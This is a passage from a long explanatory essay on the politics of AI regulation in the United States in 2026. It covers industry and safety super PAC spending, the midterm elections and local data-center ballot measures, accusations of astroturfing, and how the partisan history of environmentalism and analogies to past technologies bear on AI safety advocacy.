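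The larger purpose of such spending is to frighten other politicians, and the campaign seems to have failed at this. It provoked safety advocates and OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among Leading the Future's named donors, distanced himself from the group in October. Both networks then largely withdrew from contested races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections.

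### The November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, took the Senate by 56 to 44, and gained six governorships. Several winners had made data centers a main issue. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won by about 50 to 45 percent. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium on data centers, was elected governor of Texas. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, Annie Andrews defeated Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Estimates of how much super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent on Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

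These victories are weaker evidence than they look because Democrats won almost everywhere that year and the exit poll cannot separate anger about AI from anger at Trump. A fairer test would compare the candidates who attacked data centers with similar Democrats who said little about them, but nobody seems to have published one.

The networks' own records are also inconclusive. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided, and for 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future gave much of its help to candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. White found that in close races, the side with AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve called, and that $74.7 million went into the losing campaigns. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent against Brown in Ohio, so White's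 tally is mostly about the cryptocurrency industry, not AI.

How much the donors influenced the candidates they supported is also uncertain. Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting Donalds, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Public First Action had also promoted Donalds, in a $15 million campaign for Republicans who supported safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats Leading the Future supported, said after winning that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

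Public First can point to two clearer gains. The incoming House will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. About two dozen members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans and then persuade Trump to sign the bill.

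### Data centers on the ballot

On the same day, voters in dozens of towns and cities decided whether to restrict data centers. Published counts vary depending on which dates and measures they include.

| Who counted | What the count covers | For restrictions | For the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Law Review | 41 local measures on November 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Data Centers on the Ballot | 45 measures on November 3, early results | 39 passed or expected to | 1 |
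| Rosebud Consulting | Measures in November | 44 | 1 |
| Ballotpedia | At least 50 measures in all of 2026, 47 decided | 46 | 1 |

The second count comes from Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, the third from FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) and the last from Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). The second and third match once the five places that had not yet reported are included. The remaining difference, between 41 and 45, is probably because the counters disagreed about which measures were about data centers. Everyone agrees that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people that voted against requiring public hearings for large industrial projects.

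Some reports exaggerated what voters had approved. Mother Jones wrote that communities everywhere but Harwood had either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), made a similar claim, but the article reported only about six places that had voted specifically for a ban. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written by lawyers in The National Law Review, describes many of the measures as limited. Some apply only to facilities that use more than 25 megawatts, and others last for 180 days. The article's readers are developers, who would welcome that description, but the thresholds are a matter of record. The stricter measures include outright bans in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, each passed with more than 75 percent of the vote, and a ten-year ban in part of Kansas on facilities that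 use over 100,000 gallons of water a day.

The votes were also unrepresentative of the country. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, so they tended to be in places where many people were already angry. That makes a result of 40 to 1 less surprising, though it hardly explains margins of three to one in a city like Urbana. The new limits could also benefit the companies that have already built the most data centers, which may disappoint the voters. The National Law Review expects existing data centers to become more valuable because their owners will face less competition.

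### The charge of fake grassroots

Supporters of the AI industry say much of this opposition is *astroturf*, a campaign that wealthy donors have disguised as a movement of ordinary people. Their main target is Humans First. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), drawing on a Fox News investigation, called the group's claim to be conservative "a lie". A chapter of the Illinois Green Party had helped organize one of its protests, and several events it had billed as huge drew few people. Tylor Budowich, founder of the Innovation Council, a pro-Trump AI group, called Humans First a front for dividing conservatives.

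The account of Humans First's origins is largely correct. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reported that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in California in January 2026. The center also lent it startup money. Some of the center's money had come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile newsletter article, puts the amount at more than $12 million. At first the group had a left wing and a right wing, and Kremer ran only the right.

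The people involved do not deny the loan. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for the group and former climate organizer, told NBC News in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that the Center for AI Safety had "incubated" Humans First, which would repay the money from individual donations. Joe Allen, a colleague of Bannon's who took part in the early discussions, said "I have not been head-hunted and stooged" and pointed to his many years of criticizing AI. The center replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Kremer told the Washington Examiner in *From effective altruists to MAGA* that the left wing had departed because the two sides worked in completely different ways and did not share a vocabulary.

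These answers address only part of the charge. Allen and Kremer are clearly conservatives with views of their own, and Allen held his long before Humans First existed. But the group's website gives the impression that conservatives started the movement by themselves, which they did not. The center's reply addresses effective altruism's influence but not its money.

Critics have since made the same accusation against Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout. It offered organizers $2,000 a week, did not disclose its donors and employed Ornstein as a strategist while he was also working at the Center for AI Safety, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had said Irreplaceable originated at the center. Unions and political parties normally pay organizers, and doing so doesn't by itself make a protest fake.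 Not disclosing donors is harder to defend, especially in a campaign against the hidden power of rich people.

The industry does much the same. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Leading the Future gave at least $500,000 to Build American AI, which presented a mailing list it had built mostly through paid advertisements as evidence of "grassroots" support. Budowich's organization has its own wealthy backers, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that the organization's promised $100 million campaign for Republicans had not appeared in time for the main primaries.

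The accusations about the two groups, even if all true, would not show that donors invented the public's worry. Most Americans told pollsters they were more concerned than excited about AI years before Humans First existed, and far more people voted against data centers in their towns than ever came to its protests. But donors can influence what the groups demand on the public's behalf. People came to Humans First's events in July 2026 to object to data centers, but two months earlier the group had asked Trump, in their name, to require government approval of new models.

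## How a shared worry becomes a party issue

In 2021 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were, but by 2026 Democrats were the more worried party. Neither party changed its basic principles in those five years. Political scientists have several explanations of how a nonpartisan issue can become partisan. Some AI safety advocates also look for an explanation in American environmentalism, which had strong support in both parties until about 1990.

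### Cues and reactions

The best-known explanation is that people follow elite cues. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people take positions from politicians and commentators they trust rather than working out their own on every policy. A leader takes a side, news reports carry it to supporters, rival leaders attack it, and voters gradually learn what people like them are supposed to think. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinions on immigration, reviews research showing that cues work best when an issue is complex, when people know little about it and when the cue fits their existing beliefs.

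AI is complex, and most people know little about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States, Germany and Italy three explanations of how chatbots work. Only 24 percent chose the right one, that chatbots use prediction techniques, which is fewer than would have done so by guessing at random.

Researchers disagree about how strongly party cues affect people's views. Many experiments show partisans adopting a leader's position, but most of them use invented material. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) used real news coverage and found that most people barely changed their views. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) notes that the influence of cues varies enormously between contexts. Small effects may also add up over years.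 *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports an experiment in which corrective information made vaccines seem less harmful only when it came from someone in the reader's own party. Democrats and Republicans responded alike, so the paper attributes the present gap over vaccines mainly to the different messages each side has heard for years.

People can also react against the party in power. A voter who dislikes the president may turn against whatever he promotes without hearing from anyone on their own side. In a POLITICO poll of more than 2,000 people, many admitted to knowing little about data centers, but their views moved noticeably when the question linked data centers to Trump, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*.

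### Four triggers in state legislatures

Neither explanation depends on what an issue is about, yet some AI bills pass unanimously while others split a legislature by party. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this difference using state laws from 2019 to 2022, before most voters had heard much about AI. They propose four "partisan triggers": how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which established policy area the bill falls into. They surveyed state legislators, then traced the hearings and votes behind several of the first laws.

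| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimously in favor |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required notice and consent when AI reviews job interview videos | Both in favor |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required some employers using AI to report applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their AI pricing for discrimination | On party lines |
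| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill shows that support for a measure can depend on how the problem is defined. Its supporters first argued that the software let racial bias into decisions about bail, and wanted proof that each tool was free of it. Opponents denied that the tools considered race, or replied that the existing bail system was less fair. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement and argued that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. Every legislator could accept that version, but it did less, since a tool can still be biased when its workings are public.

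Republicans in Illinois had accepted a rule requiring companies to tell applicants about the AI. Some of them objected when the state changed its approach and asked for statistics, even though the new rule had no means of enforcement.

The two Colorado bills attracted very different witnesses. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed the insurance bill or asked for large exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill. That bill covered schools as well as the police, which may have kept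 the debate from becoming the usual argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", which means moving an issue into a policy area where the parties are less likely to fight.

An industry can also push Republicans toward regulation if AI threatens its business. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, helped draft the Idaho law because its members lose customers when courts release defendants without bail. In 2024, at the music industry's request, Tennessee's Republican legislature unanimously passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn cited that law a year later in resisting the ban on state AI laws.

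Five laws are too few to show which trigger matters most, because several triggers varied together. The Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, their policy area and whether they regulated businesses or government. Racial bias came up in both debates, so it does not guarantee a party-line vote by itself. The study also covered only bills that passed, and partisanship may have blocked others.

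Their survey has a different weakness, which is its small sample. They wrote to 7,355 legislators and heard from 129, about 43 of them Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few responses, a gap of less than about 18 points between the parties could easily be due to chance. The survey is therefore better evidence of the large disagreements than of the agreements. Among Democrats, 67 percent supported formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and 51 percent of Democrats but 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits. The parties were only 6 points apart on whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern.

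Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats could vote for a mild law as a first step, and Republicans could vote for it to head off a stronger one. The FRONTIER Act has followed this pattern since the midterms. Its Democratic sponsor asked for more once her party had won the House, while its Republican sponsor held back.

But more attention to AI does not have to drive the parties apart. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI famous. Support for government regulation rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, which halved the gap. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so some of the narrowing may be due to chance, but the parties showed no sign of moving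 apart. Officials from both parties expected similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about policy.

### How environmentalism became partisan

Jeffrey Heninger studied environmentalism for AI Impacts, a research group, to learn how the AI safety movement could avoid becoming partisan. In the 1980s, American environmentalism had support in both parties. Ronald Reagan wanted smaller government, but he called the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, "a monumental achievement", and the Senate ratified it unanimously. His administration also played a large part in creating the international panel that reports on climate science. In 1990, more than 70 percent of people in each party wanted the government to spend more on the environment.

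Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* (AI Impacts) traces the partisan split over the environment to two alliances. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, had studied under one of the first scientists to work on global warming and led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the hot, dry summer of 1988, environmental groups made the climate their main cause, because campaigners for forests, clean air or saving energy could all present their proposals as ways to cut carbon dioxide. Scientists and environmentalists increasingly worked with Democrats. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party politics, endorsed them.

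Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed the other alliance. They founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements and politicians. Conservative think tanks took money from the industry and published doubts about climate science. But most of these think tanks had no public position on the climate until about 1996, and Heninger thinks environmentalists might have won some of them over. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, his summary of the argument, says that environmentalists neglected Republicans who were still receptive, which gave the companies an opening.

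Two Democratic proposals widened the opening. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax that covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which produce almost no carbon dioxide, and then granted exemptions to one industry after another. It had to abandon the tax, and Republicans used it in the campaign that won them the House in 1994. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue negotiations over such a treaty, which Clinton signed but never sent to the Senate. Surveys before and after the debate found no change in overall public opinion, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration and strong Republicans away from it, as one would expect if both were following cues.

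In the United States, the partisan gap on some environmental questions grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* cites a 2021 survey of 17 rich countries in which the American gap was almost twice as wide as any other. Seven countries had no significant gap, including France and South Korea, whose politics are about as bitter as America's. Heninger concludes that the American split was avoidable.

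He also argues that it did not help the movement. Republican support for environmental spending fell steeply over the next 20 years while Democratic support stayed about the same, so total support declined. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s, and far fewer afterwards. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but would not ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents could still act alone, but their successors could undo their actions, as Trump did when he left the Paris climate agreement that Barack Obama had negotiated.

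The opinion data show fairly clearly that partisanship did not make environmentalism more popular. The count of laws is weaker evidence, because Congress needed to create a framework for clean air and water only once, and later governments could do a good deal under the old laws. Support for government spending in general also fell in the early 1990s, which would have hurt environmental spending even without a party split.

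### The fossil fuel objection

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a critique in the style of an academic referee's report, accepts that Clinton and Gore may deserve some blame for the partisan split but finds little evidence that the environmental movement does. Heninger argues largely by ruling out other explanations, and he says little about what the movement should have done or what would have happened next. The reviewer complains that he seems to assume environmentalists could have produced a Republican equivalent of Al Gore.

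The reviewer suggests that a clash was inevitable because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies wanted incompatible things and each was strong enough to capture a party. The clash came in the 1990s because politicians first proposed measures then that would cost the companies a lot of money. The Montreal Protocol fits this explanation, since it mainly affected a few chemical companies, and the largest of them came to support it.

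Heninger's international comparison also largely fits the objection. The seven countries without a partisan gap were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. All but Britain produce very little oil, gas or coal, so they had no large domestic industry with a reason to recruit a party. Britain is an exception, since it had North Sea oil and its Conservatives still supported climate policy.

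The American partisan gap on climate kept growing even after the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, closed in 2001 and some of its members accepted climate science. Industry money may have been needed to start the split but not to continue it, because by then politicians and voters had their own reasons to stay with their side. Heninger does not excuse the companies. He concentrates on environmentalists because activists can change only their own behavior. That focus is sensible in a guide for campaigners, but it is a poor way to decide who caused the split.

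### Comparing the explanations with opinion on AI

In Pew Research Center surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2022 and 2023. Both groups were probably responding to ChatGPT, and party conflict is not needed to explain the increase. Their levels of concern began to diverge only afterwards.

If voters follow their leaders, Republicans, and especially Trump's firmest supporters, should have become less worried about AI as he embraced it. Concern did fall among conservative Republicans, but it hardly changed among moderates. In an early 2026 poll, 55 percent of Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans supported a new data center in their area, compared with 38 percent of his other voters and 36 percent of Kamala Harris's, according to *Data centers are growing political* (2026). The timing fits this explanation less well. Republican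 concern fell ten points after 2023, and four of those points came while Joe Biden was still president, though a change that small may be partly sampling error.

Republican opposition to local data centers then grew despite Trump's support for them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* found that 38 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats opposed new data centers in their area in early 2026. By summer the figures were 54 and 69 percent, according to the center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. A July POLITICO poll, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, found opposition growing faster among Democrats, but it asked about sites within three miles and compared Trump and Harris voters rather than parties. Both polls suggest that a political leader's position has limited influence on an issue as concrete as a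 nearby building.

Cues from political leaders explain the Democrats less well. Democratic concern rose by 5 points between 2024 and 2025, but as late as March 2026 Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that few political leaders had taken a strong stand on AI. Reaction against the party in power fits better. Republicans were the more worried party under Biden, the parties drew level within months of Trump's return, and Democrats then moved ahead. However, hardly anyone associated AI with Biden in 2021, so the early Republican worry must have had another source. The next Democratic presidency would be a better test. If that president also promoted AI and Republican concern rose again, it would be hard to explain the rise by anything except the change of power.

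Rival definitions of the problem can explain why the partisan gap is much wider for some harms than others. The October 2026 polls found the widest gap on inequality, a subject on which people can apply opinions they already hold. They have fewer existing opinions about machines escaping control. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which drew on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, sorted people by whom they expected AI to help and hurt. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that these beliefs already followed party lines to some extent. A single survey cannot show whether people got these beliefs from their party.

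Fear of losing work seems to have become partisan very recently. *The Politics of AI* reports that Democrats use AI more often than Republicans, and that education accounts for the difference. Education does not account for the gap in fear of losing a job to AI, which the researchers could not detect before 2026. By early that year, 37 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Politics probably contributed to the gap, because it should have appeared earlier if Democrats were simply in more exposed jobs.

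The evidence on policy tools is mixed. Based on the state laws, Republicans would be expected to accept notices and disclosure but resist government control, and most Republican leaders do. But the conservatives behind the May 2026 letter to Trump asked for government approval of powerful models before release, which is about as strict as any measure proposed. They defined the problem as one of national security and dangerous materials, areas where Republicans have long accepted strict controls.

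Interest groups have not split by party over AI as they did over climate change. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that the reputations of all the AI companies except Anthropic have shifted to the right. But AI money goes to both parties and comes from both supporters and opponents of regulation. Safety advocates also have Republican allies like Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, whereas environmentalists had no such allies in 1993. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 19* that AI divides donors, staff and policy experts across the usual party lines, while its effects on ordinary voters are slower and less clear. Voters could still divide by party first, with politicians following them.

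### Experiments with party cues

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing people the same AI policy and varying only who supports it. No published experiment has settled which is right, though several come close.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters in May 2026 about a plan for the government to test advanced AI before release. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77 percent supported the plan after being told that Trump was considering it. No group was asked about the plan without his name, so the poll can't show how much his name affected support. Demand Progress, a progressive group, left the same gap in *Preemption polling toplines final* (2025). It told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill to block state AI laws, and about 70 percent wanted their leaders to oppose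 it, but it did not ask the same question without the names. The Institute for Family Studies did randomly vary the party of the candidates it described, but it was testing whether an AI position would win votes, not whether a party's support changes what people think of the position.

The largest experiment on political messages about AI used no party labels. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People mostly moved away from their initial opinions. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The researchers conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization, but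 because they tested arguments without parties, their results may not apply when Trump makes the argument. In a smaller follow-up about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, similarly found that good news about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation, again without a party cue. In contrast, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. This shows that partisanship can affect trust in an AI product, which is quite different from opinions on AI law. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favor of moderating AI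 output than others were, much like their leaders, but it did not establish whether supporters were following leaders or leaders were following supporters.

Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a plan for another trial that may help a little. It would ask people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before giving their views on AI, but it doesn't name parties either, and Wang has posted no results. A decisive experiment would need to present a real policy in versions that name no sponsor, Trump, or a leading Democrat, and to interview people again some months later. It would show reaction against Trump if Democrats turned against the policy when they learned that he supported it, and cue-following if Republicans warmed to it.

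### The argument over a mass movement

AI safety advocates have to choose a strategy without this evidence. In September 2025 the writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, advised them against seeking a mass following. One of his reasons was that people join a movement for a specific demand and judge success by whether they get it, but the right demands in AI safety keep changing. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its demand would already have been useless. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Members of an AI safety movement would have no similar measure of extinction risk, so they couldn't tell whether a new demand was progress or betrayal.

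Leicht expected other causes to take over such a movement, since jobs, inequality and dislike of big companies recruit more people than loss of control does. He also thought organizing would make existing support less influential. In his view, senators took opposition to the 2025 ban on state AI laws seriously because it looked spontaneous, and they would dismiss the same opposition if safety funders had paid for it. He preferred narrow groups that could honestly claim to represent particular people, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

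Events have supported parts of this. Opponents did accuse Humans First and Irreplaceable of being fake, and the groups' events drew people whose main complaints were data centers, surveillance and cheating. But politicians did not stop believing that the public was worried. Candidates campaigned on the issue throughout 2026, and some who had taken the industry's money supported regulation anyway.

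Organizers reply that only a large number of supporters will bring results. As Leicht himself reports, many of them think quiet work with officials has achieved all it can, given the industry's lobbying and an unsympathetic administration. They also have an opportunity, because AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue in March 2026, though it ranked only 30th of 40, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which a climate coalition commissioned.

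Polls overstate how readily people act on their worries about AI. In the three-country experiment, about 43 percent of people said they would sign a petition on AI, and about 3 percent did. More urgent warnings may not help. In 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and those given the 2026 date were hardly more alarmed than those given 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. This suggests that organizers will do better by recruiting people who are already worried than by trying to frighten the rest. That would make the takeover Leicht fears more likely.

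Some people doubt that staying bipartisan is worth the effort. The critical review of Heninger's work suggests that without Gore, neither party might have done anything serious about the climate. Gore came very close to winning the presidency in 2000, and one committed party in power may pass more legislation than two lukewarm ones. The best evidence for this is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, which Democrats passed with no Republican votes. But Republicans cut short many of its tax credits three years later, which is the best evidence against relying on one party. They did so in the same budget bill from which the Senate had removed the ban on state AI laws.

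AI safety rules would be harder for one party to pass than climate spending was. Democrats could pass the 2022 climate law with a bare majority because it was mostly taxes and subsidies, which fit the special rules for budget bills. A requirement to test or license AI models would probably not fit, so Democrats would need Republican votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature. A treaty with China would need two-thirds of the Senate, and an agreement that avoided the Senate could end with the next president, as the Paris agreement did. Acting alone has worked better for Democrats in the states. Democratic legislatures in New York, California and Colorado have passed some of the country's most far-reaching AI laws, which federal pre-emption would threaten.

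## How arguments from earlier technologies work and how to test them

Heninger looked to environmentalism for lessons about AI safety, and nearly everyone in the AI debate reasons this way at some point. Marc Andreessen cites old panics over electric lighting, Geoffrey Hinton cites nuclear weapons, and the organizers of the October 2026 walkout took the nuclear freeze rally as their model. Their arguments share a form:

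1. An earlier technology had a certain feature and led to a certain outcome.
2. AI has the same feature.
3. So we should expect the same outcome from AI.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* uses cigarettes to illustrate how an argument from analogy works. The argument is that cigarettes do harm and governments regulate them, so governments should regulate AI too, since it might also do more harm than good. No two things are alike in every way, so the argument depends on whether AI and cigarettes are alike in the ways that matter for the conclusion.

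### Four conclusions from one case

People use earlier technologies to argue about how dangerous AI is, whether anyone can restrain it, what people would lose by restraining it, and which political strategy works. A case can be good evidence on one of these questions and irrelevant to the others. The destruction of Hiroshima showed how dangerous nuclear weapons were, but it isn't evidence of whether governments could stop them from spreading, what countries lost by building fewer nuclear power stations, or whether the nuclear freeze campaign chose good tactics.

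Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences. Most of the similarities concern danger, such as arms races and the risk of miscalculation, while many of the differences concern control. Both technologies depend on a scarce physical input that governments can monitor, since a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and training an advanced AI model requires large numbers of specialized chips. But a nuclear power station can run on fuel that is useless for a bomb, while an AI system that helps a chemist design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a developer has released a model openly, anyone can copy it. AI development is also mostly private, with companies building 51 of the notable models of 2023 and governments building two.

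Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should concentrate on limiting what countries do with AI. They point to a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, which did not limit either country's ability to hack. The argument is strongest for models that already exist. They accept that governments can still use chips to control models that nobody has built yet. The equal count of ten similarities and ten differences means very little, since one difference (that software can be copied) may matter more for control than all the similarities together.

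### Testing a comparison

One test is whether the feature caused the outcome. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people credit deterrence, treaties, moral revulsion or luck. This history is encouraging for an AI treaty if treaties prevented nuclear use, but it offers no guidance if luck did.

AI also has to have the feature, which is easy to assume when the comparison is vivid. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from the paper over which Timnit Gebru left Google, describes a language model as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) accepts that this is literally true of how developers train the models, which learn to reproduce the probabilities in their training text. But most people who have used ChatGPT can see that it does more than repeat what it has read. Training that resembles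 parroting doesn't necessarily produce a system with a parrot's limits.

Features that a new technology lacks in comparison with an older one can sometimes appear later. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* compares AI with dangerous germs and finds that disease control has mandatory reporting, known bodies that receive the reports, and safety standards that mostly work when laboratories follow them. AI lacked most of this when the essay appeared. New York's RAISE Act has since added a duty to report serious failures, so the difference in reporting was partly due to the law at the time rather than the technology.

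Lists of foolish fears tend to leave out the warnings that were correct, because people stop calling a warning a panic once it has proved right. Such lists seldom include tobacco or leaded gasoline, although people warned about both for years while the companies that sold them denied the danger.

The quickest check is whether an opponent could just as easily find an example that points the other way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries about losing control of AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a fair warning to anyone who is certain that superhuman AI is impossible. But it is weak evidence that superhuman AI is likely, because an opponent could cite the perpetual motion machine, which experts correctly called impossible.

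Opposing sides can draw on the same case. In a 2023 statement, leading AI researchers compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's center for international security, replied that AI is more like nuclear winter, a slow and uncertain chain of disruptions that would follow a war. Both comparisons involve nuclear weapons, but they imply different priorities. Disagreements over which comparison fits are not new. The Rockefeller Foundation describes the Johnson administration's 1965 debate over Vietnam as a dispute about whether the situation was more like Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler, or more like Korea.

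### The argument that past panics were wrong

The most popular historical argument against concern about AI risk is that people have always feared new technology and have usually been wrong. Adam Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) gives the fullest version. Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially when young people use it. Many people gain from a technopanic. Campaign groups raise money with alarming numbers, reporters print the worst findings, politicians promise action, and companies sell protection. For example, when parents worried about predators on social networks, some makers of age-checking software tried to get lawmakers to require their products.

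Thierer's best example is Gmail. When Google introduced it in 2004, its software scanned messages to choose advertisements, and some privacy campaigners wanted the practice banned. By 2012 about 425 million people used the service. Thierer says they had come to understand that no human was reading their mail and that they could use another email service if they objected.

This shows that people accepted Gmail, not that the critics were wrong. Google announced in 2017 that it would stop scanning messages for advertising. Thierer also tentatively suggests that panics pass because new fears crowd out old ones, journalists lose interest, or people adapt. Any of these can happen even when the original fear was justified, since people can get bored with a real danger or adapt to a real loss. The option of using something else also did much to make Gmail tolerable, but people would not have that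 option with an AI system that had escaped human control.

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the idea to warnings of extinction. Their signs of a technopanic include apocalyptic language, references to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls and silence about the downsides of those controls. They say the label doesn't mean AI is harmless. This concession is important because all their signs concern the way people talk, and people would presumably also use apocalyptic language if the threat were real.

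A similar argument is common in the debate over jobs. Basharzad, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, recalls that the economist David Ricardo warned during the Industrial Revolution that machinery could be "very injurious" to workers. Basharzad thinks governments should do nothing about AI until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. But for roughly the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution, British workers' real wages stagnated while the owners of capital prospered. So although Ricardo looks wrong when 1820 is compared with today, his warning looks fairly perceptive about the 20 years that followed.

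The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, is often cited on the skeptical side. One of her examples is Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and decided that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Parents and experts had similar worries about novels, comic books, television and video games before they reached social media. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

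1. A new technology spreads and people become alarmed about its effects, usually on children.
2. Politicians take up the alarm and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology.
4. Their results come too late to guide policy, and a newer technology starts the cycle again.

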